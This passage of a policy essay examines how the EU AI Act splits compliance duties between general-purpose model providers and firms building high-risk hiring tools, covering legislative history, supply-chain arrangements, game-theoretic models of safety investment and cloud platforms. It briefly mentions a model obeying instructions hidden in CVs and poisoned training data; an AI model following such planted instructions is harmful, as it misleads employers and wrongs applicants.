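The firm's claim against the model company would depend on their contract, and standard terms may limit it to a year's fees or less.

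### Does the model provider's breach excuse the software firm?

Under the Act, a business that provides a high-risk system is responsible for that system even if the provider of the underlying model broke the law. If the system lacks adequate technical documentation, a national authority can order the business to correct the problem or take the system off the market, whoever caused the problem.

The supplier's breach could still affect the size of a fine on the business that built on its model. Article 99(7) tells authorities to consider, among other things, how responsible the business was, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and what it did to reduce the harm. A business that asked for the information in writing, tested what it could and warned its customers about the remaining gap would have a better case for a lower fine than one that never asked.

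Letters and complaints to the AI Office show that the firm tried to comply, but also that it knew information was missing. If it kept selling the tool without evidence that the tool met the Act's requirements, an authority could treat the breach as intentional. When essential information is missing and the firm's own tests cannot replace it, the safer course is to change models before putting the tool on the market.

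## Should more of the burden fall on model providers?

A business that builds on another company's model is responsible for the finished product even if the model provider breaks the law. From 2021 to 2023, lawmakers considered several other ways to divide the duties, and researchers still disagree about whether lawmakers chose well.

### How the present split arose

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems by their use and did not mention general-purpose models. As Engler and Renda (2022) explain in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a system could be high-risk only if it had a high-risk purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. Its developer would therefore almost always have escaped the rules, while a firm that built a hiring tool on the model would have carried all the provider's duties.

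The Council first moved to confirm this approach and then reversed it. In November 2021 its Slovenian presidency proposed a clause saying that placing a general-purpose system on the market did not by itself trigger the Act. In May 2022 the French presidency instead proposed that developers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes should themselves meet many of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data and accuracy. The draft exempted small and medium-sized firms, and developers that ruled out high-risk use and had no good reason to expect misuse.

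OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during negotiations over the Act. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position with separate duties for "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Every provider of these models would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of its training data, run a quality management system and give downstream firms the documents they needed.

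France, Germany and Italy opposed putting more of the burden on model providers in a joint paper in November 2023. They argued that the risks lay in how AI is used rather than in the technology, and they wanted codes of conduct for foundation models, with no fines at first. France and Germany also had young model companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that strict rules might have held back.

Negotiators announced a deal on 9 December 2023, according to GIS Reports' *The AI Act*. The deal gave each side part of what it wanted, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for models with systemic risk. For a firm that builds on an ordinary model, the result is closer to the 2021 proposal than to Parliament's position, because the firm gets information about the model but nobody has a duty to make the model safe.

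### Seven kinds of supply chain

Engler and Renda argued that the 2021 proposal assumed a simple chain with one provider and one user. They described seven arrangements that were already common. The table shows who would have been responsible for a high-risk system under that proposal.

| Arrangement | Example | Who would have been responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system for its own use | Software that assigns tasks to warehouse staff | The company |
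| A contractor builds a system for a client | Fraud detection for a bank | The client, which may not fully understand the system |
| A company sells access through an app or API | Facial recognition | The seller, unless a client gives a general-purpose model a high-risk use |
| A vendor sells software that trains itself on the client's data | Setting college tuition prices | Probably the vendor |
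| A product keeps learning from its users | Robotic arms | The vendor, unless the new data substantially modify the product |
| One company builds a system and another fine-tunes it | A chatbot retrained on insurance information | The second company if only its use is high-risk; otherwise one or both |
| A company combines several systems | Software that monitors students during exams | Usually the company that combines them |

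Neither the vendor nor the college can check the whole tuition system, because the vendor controls the code and the college controls the data. The ranking tool presents a similar problem because the software firm knows how the tool will be used but can reach the model only through an API. Engler and Renda thought that API-only access made it very difficult to meet the high-risk requirements. They wanted the Act to discourage such access for high-risk products, either by making model providers collaborate with their customers before and after release or by encouraging them to hand over the model itself.

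That now looks too pessimistic about testing, since a firm can measure accuracy and bias through an API. But the seven types show why always holding the original developer responsible would give odd results. A contractor that builds a bank's fraud detector knows exactly what the bank will use it for, while a company that sells API access to thousands of firms doesn't know exactly what each one will use it for.

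### The case for more duties upstream

A model provider knows how it trained its model, hears about failures from many customers and can change the weights. If the model obeys instructions hidden in CVs, the provider may be able to correct this once for all its customers. Otherwise, each firm that makes a hiring tool has to build its own filter.

Large model companies are also in a strong position to refuse requests. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map links between about 9,700 organisations. Among links in which one organisation supplied another, Google had the most, with 426, followed by Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Anthropic. The search started from 36 model providers, so the large ones were likely to look central, and a count of links does not measure bargaining power. Still, the result is consistent with small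 customers mostly having to accept standard contracts as they are.

The market alone may not lead model providers to do enough safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one provider supplies several competing firms and negotiates a fee with each. The provider's safety work benefits all the firms, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees, so it may do too little. The firms could then gain by jointly paying for more safety work, but they do not do so when each negotiates separately.

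*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the cost will tend to invest too little in preventing it. A model company whose contracts pass discrimination claims on to its customers is close to that position.

### The case for keeping duties with the product

The same general-purpose model can suggest recipes and rank job applicants, and only the business that chooses the use knows how serious a mistake would be. Many final uses of these models are hard or impossible to foresee. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) says this explains a general reluctance to hold their developers liable for downstream harm.

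Engler and Renda objected to the French presidency's draft because even a responsible provider with ample resources could not document its model for every possible use, and assessing each foreseeable use separately might be impossible. The provider would also spread the cost over all its customers, so the maker of a recipe app would help pay for safety work on hiring tools. Schnurr warns that the present Act already has a milder form of this problem, and expects that some suppliers outside the high-risk areas will have to support their customers' high-risk compliance.

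An official assessment of the model could also give firms false confidence and lead them, for example, to skip their own bias tests. Engler and Renda wanted the law to warn firms against relying on such an assessment.

These are good arguments against making model providers assess every use, but weaker ones against making them share what they already know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) accepts that users understand their own use best, but adds that they may not know about faults that someone earlier in the chain has found.

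### Dividing duties by ability

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) would divide duties according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits from the product, and who has the skill and resources to act. For the ranking tool, the model company would look for general faults, the software firm would test for bias in hiring, and the retailer would supervise its recruiters. Teichmann thinks the Act largely follows this pattern.

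The principles help less when they conflict. Suppose an update to the model lowers the scores of older applicants. The model company controls the update and can reverse it, but the software firm can better foresee the effect on hiring, and all three businesses benefit from the tool. Teichmann would decide unclear cases by asking who has control and capability, so the model company would have to repair the update, though the software firm would still have to discover the problem. Teichmann also claims that this division gives nobody tasks they can't do, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a firm to prove claims about a model it can't inspect.

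Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, are more worried about fixed roles. A service may call on other companies' software only when a user makes a request, so some supply chains last only as long as that request. Meyers et al. propose "value-chain neutrality", under which the law would not favour one way of organising the chain over another without a good reason.

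Meyers and colleagues accept that one business should have the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, because otherwise several companies might repeat the same checks. Once the product is in use and unexpected harm appears, they want every business in the chain to make sure the others have the information they need. This would fill a gap in the Act, which does not require providers of models without systemic risk to monitor them after release, or require those providers and downstream businesses to tell each other about serious incidents. Meyers and colleagues also suggest a shared database of AI incidents, like those used in aviation and cybersecurity.

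A duty shared by every company is hard to enforce, since each can argue that another should have spoken up. Meyers and colleagues therefore call for clearer enforcement and a way to settle disputes. The Omnibus has since made some refusals to help punishable, but only for high-risk products.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to examine which company a safety rule should target. Its model has a regulator, a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology for a particular use. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and the game has five steps.

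1. R announces minimum safety levels, θ_G for the developer and θ_D for the specialist.
2. G and D agree on G's share of the revenue, δ.
3. G brings the technology to safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
4. D raises safety to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns rβ₁, so a safer product earns more.

Each company wants the largest profit, which the paper calls utility:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

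U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Either company can also walk away, and then both earn nothing.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, so δ = 0.5. Without rules, each company adds safety until the cost of adding a little more would exceed its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50.

Now R requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. This rule gives G a reason to stop contributing, even though the product was already safer than that. Without the rule, if G had done nothing, D would have stopped at 0.25 and G would have earned only 0.125. With the rule, if G does nothing, D has to supply the whole 0.49 itself or leave the market. D stays, because its revenue of 0.245 is slightly more than its cost of 0.2401. G then earns 0.245 for no work, more than the 0.1875 it earned before.

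The table applies the paper's formulas to four sets of rules, with the revenue split equally in each.

| Rules | G's safety level, β₀ | Final safety, β₁ | U_G | U_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist only, θ_D = 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist only, θ_D = 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Both, θ_G = 0.50 and θ_D = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

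With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to D lowers safety. Below 0.375, G earns more by continuing to contribute. At 0.50 or above, the rule cannot lower safety, but G still leaves most of the safety work to D. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every revenue split that gives both companies a share, there is a weak rule that backfires. In their version of the example, the companies renegotiate the split after R announces the rule. G's share rises to about 88%, and final safety is again 0.49.

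When rules apply to both companies, safety doubles and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Without a rule, D would be tempted to do less after G had done its share.

The backfiring result depends on several assumptions. D must be able to replace all the safety work that G stops doing, which it could not do if the model were poisoned and only G could repair it. The regulator must enforce the rule, or D could ignore it and stop at 0.25. G must know the rule before it invests and must not have to pay for the harm its model causes. D also has no other supplier in the game, whereas a real firm might switch to a developer that did more safety work.

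Tsoy found no backfiring in an economic model with competing downstream firms and different assumptions about costs and fees. When the provider does more safety work, the firms may do less, but total safety does not fall. A minimum standard for the finished product never lowers total safety, though a very strict one could lead firms to stop using the provider's AI model. Tsoy's analysis also assumes perfect enforcement, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The disagreement suggests that backfiring is not a general effect of regulation but depends on how companies share costs and revenue.

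A hiring tool built on an ordinary model is fairly close to the specialist-only case. The tool's maker must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, while the model provider only has to document its model. Whether the rule is weak in the paper's sense depends on how much accuracy authorities demand and how accurate such tools would be without the Act, and neither is known yet.

### Who can fix a fault most cheaply?

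Engler and Renda would give each duty to the "cheapest cost avoider", the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's term for whoever can find and reduce a risk most efficiently. They ask separately who can most easily detect the risk and who can best act on it, and the answers may differ.

Who should bear the burden for the ranking tool depends on the fault. If the text extractor scrambles two-column CVs, the software firm can find and fix the problem. If the retailer asks for a degree that the job doesn't need, only the retailer can sensibly change that. If the model handles Polish badly, the software firm may notice first, but the model company can fix it for every customer.

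Tsoy's model offers a way to compare the costs of such a fix. Safety training on a firm's own data suits its product better, but the provider's training helps every firm. The safety level of firm i's product depends on

k_i + (n + 1)^ρ

where k_i is the number of training examples the firm adds, n is the number the provider adds, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's examples carry over to the firm's task.

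Suppose ρ is 0.5. If the provider adds 9,999 examples, the second term rises from 1 to 100, which saves each firm from collecting 99 examples. If all examples cost the same, it is cheaper overall for the provider to do the work once more than 101 firms need the fix. The break-even point is probably much lower for a fault in reading Polish, because ρ is probably higher. For one employer's unusual job criteria, ρ would be close to zero and training by the provider would be nearly useless.

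This supports requiring model providers to fix general faults, but it doesn't show that they should pay the full cost. Customers could share it through higher fees.

### Is information useful if the supplier doesn't know the use?

A model provider can report some facts without knowing that its model will be used in a hiring tool, such as how accurately the model reads different languages, which attacks have succeeded and when a version will be withdrawn. The software firm that builds the tool can judge what those facts mean for it. The provider can also report poisoned data, planned changes and known faults without knowing how the model will be used, and these are the facts the firm is least able to find out for itself.

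Other information depends on how the model is used. The provider cannot say what error rate is acceptable in a shortlist or whether a career break should count against an applicant. Engler and Renda suggested a middle course in which the provider lists the uses it intended, those it considers unsafe and the precautions it recommends for each. Such a list would help most with common uses, because a provider with many customers in recruitment could reasonably write a page on hiring but could hardly write one on every specialist trade.

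The argument for leaving the burden on downstream businesses is therefore much weaker against requiring model providers to disclose known faults than against requiring them to certify that a model is safe for hiring. Annex XII does not require providers to disclose known faults.

### What can smaller businesses bear?

Both sides can claim to protect small firms. A start-up that makes hiring tools may need written agreements with several suppliers. Meyers and colleagues warn that these agreements could raise costs and keep small firms out of high-risk markets, even when a supplier's component has little effect on compliance.

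But some model developers are small too. If every model provider had the duties Parliament wanted in 2023, a large company could spread the cost over thousands of customers, while a start-up with one specialised model could not. The French presidency's exemption for smaller developers would have avoided this problem, but their customers would have received less help with products that still had to meet the full standard.

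Teichmann would scale duties to resources. A small company that fine-tunes an open model for a narrow use would test that use and record its limits, while the original developer would make any basic improvements. This works if the developer is a large company, but a group of volunteers may be unable to do the work. When a business uses a fully open model in a high-risk product, Engler and Renda would leave that business entirely responsible for the product because it can examine the model, though a start-up may lack the skills to do so.

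It would make more sense to scale testing requirements to a model company's size than to scale disclosure requirements. New tests can be expensive, but sharing existing results usually costs little beyond protecting confidential details. A small company could then do fewer tests but still tell its customers what it had found.

### Cloud and model platforms

Many firms get models through a cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Model Garden, rather than directly from the developer. These platforms offer many companies' models together with the computing power to run them. Other firms download models from a repository such as Hugging Face. Meyers and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Google's platform hosted more than 130 models and Microsoft's more than 1,700.

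These businesses can be very influential. Cen and colleagues scored organisations by how far upstream they sit in the network. Among the organisations with the most links, Together AI and Amazon scored highest for supplying models. Both host other companies' models, though Amazon also develops its own.

The Act barely mentions such platforms, and Meyers and colleagues find that none of its roles fits them well. A distributor makes AI systems available, but platforms mostly offer models. Treating a platform as a model provider would require it to document training it did not do. It might count as a supplier under Article 25, but the wording is unclear. Meyers and colleagues would take account of how far a platform selects and supervises its models. Their approach would give large cloud companies more duties than a simple repository, even though Amazon and Microsoft, which both run model platforms,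 supported or contributed to the project behind the paper.

Platforms are difficult for all three positions. Moving duties upstream doesn't help if the platform changes the model after its developer has documented it, for example through quantization. Leaving duties with the product maker doesn't help either, because it may not know about the change. Dividing duties by ability works better, but only after someone has worked out what each platform controls, which differs between platforms and sometimes between models on the same platform.

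A narrow duty could still cover the most useful help. A platform that runs a model could tell customers which version they are using, disclose any changes it makes and pass on warnings from the developer. It would not have to explain the training data or assess hiring tools. A repository that only stores files could do less, because it may not know who still uses a model they downloaded a year ago.
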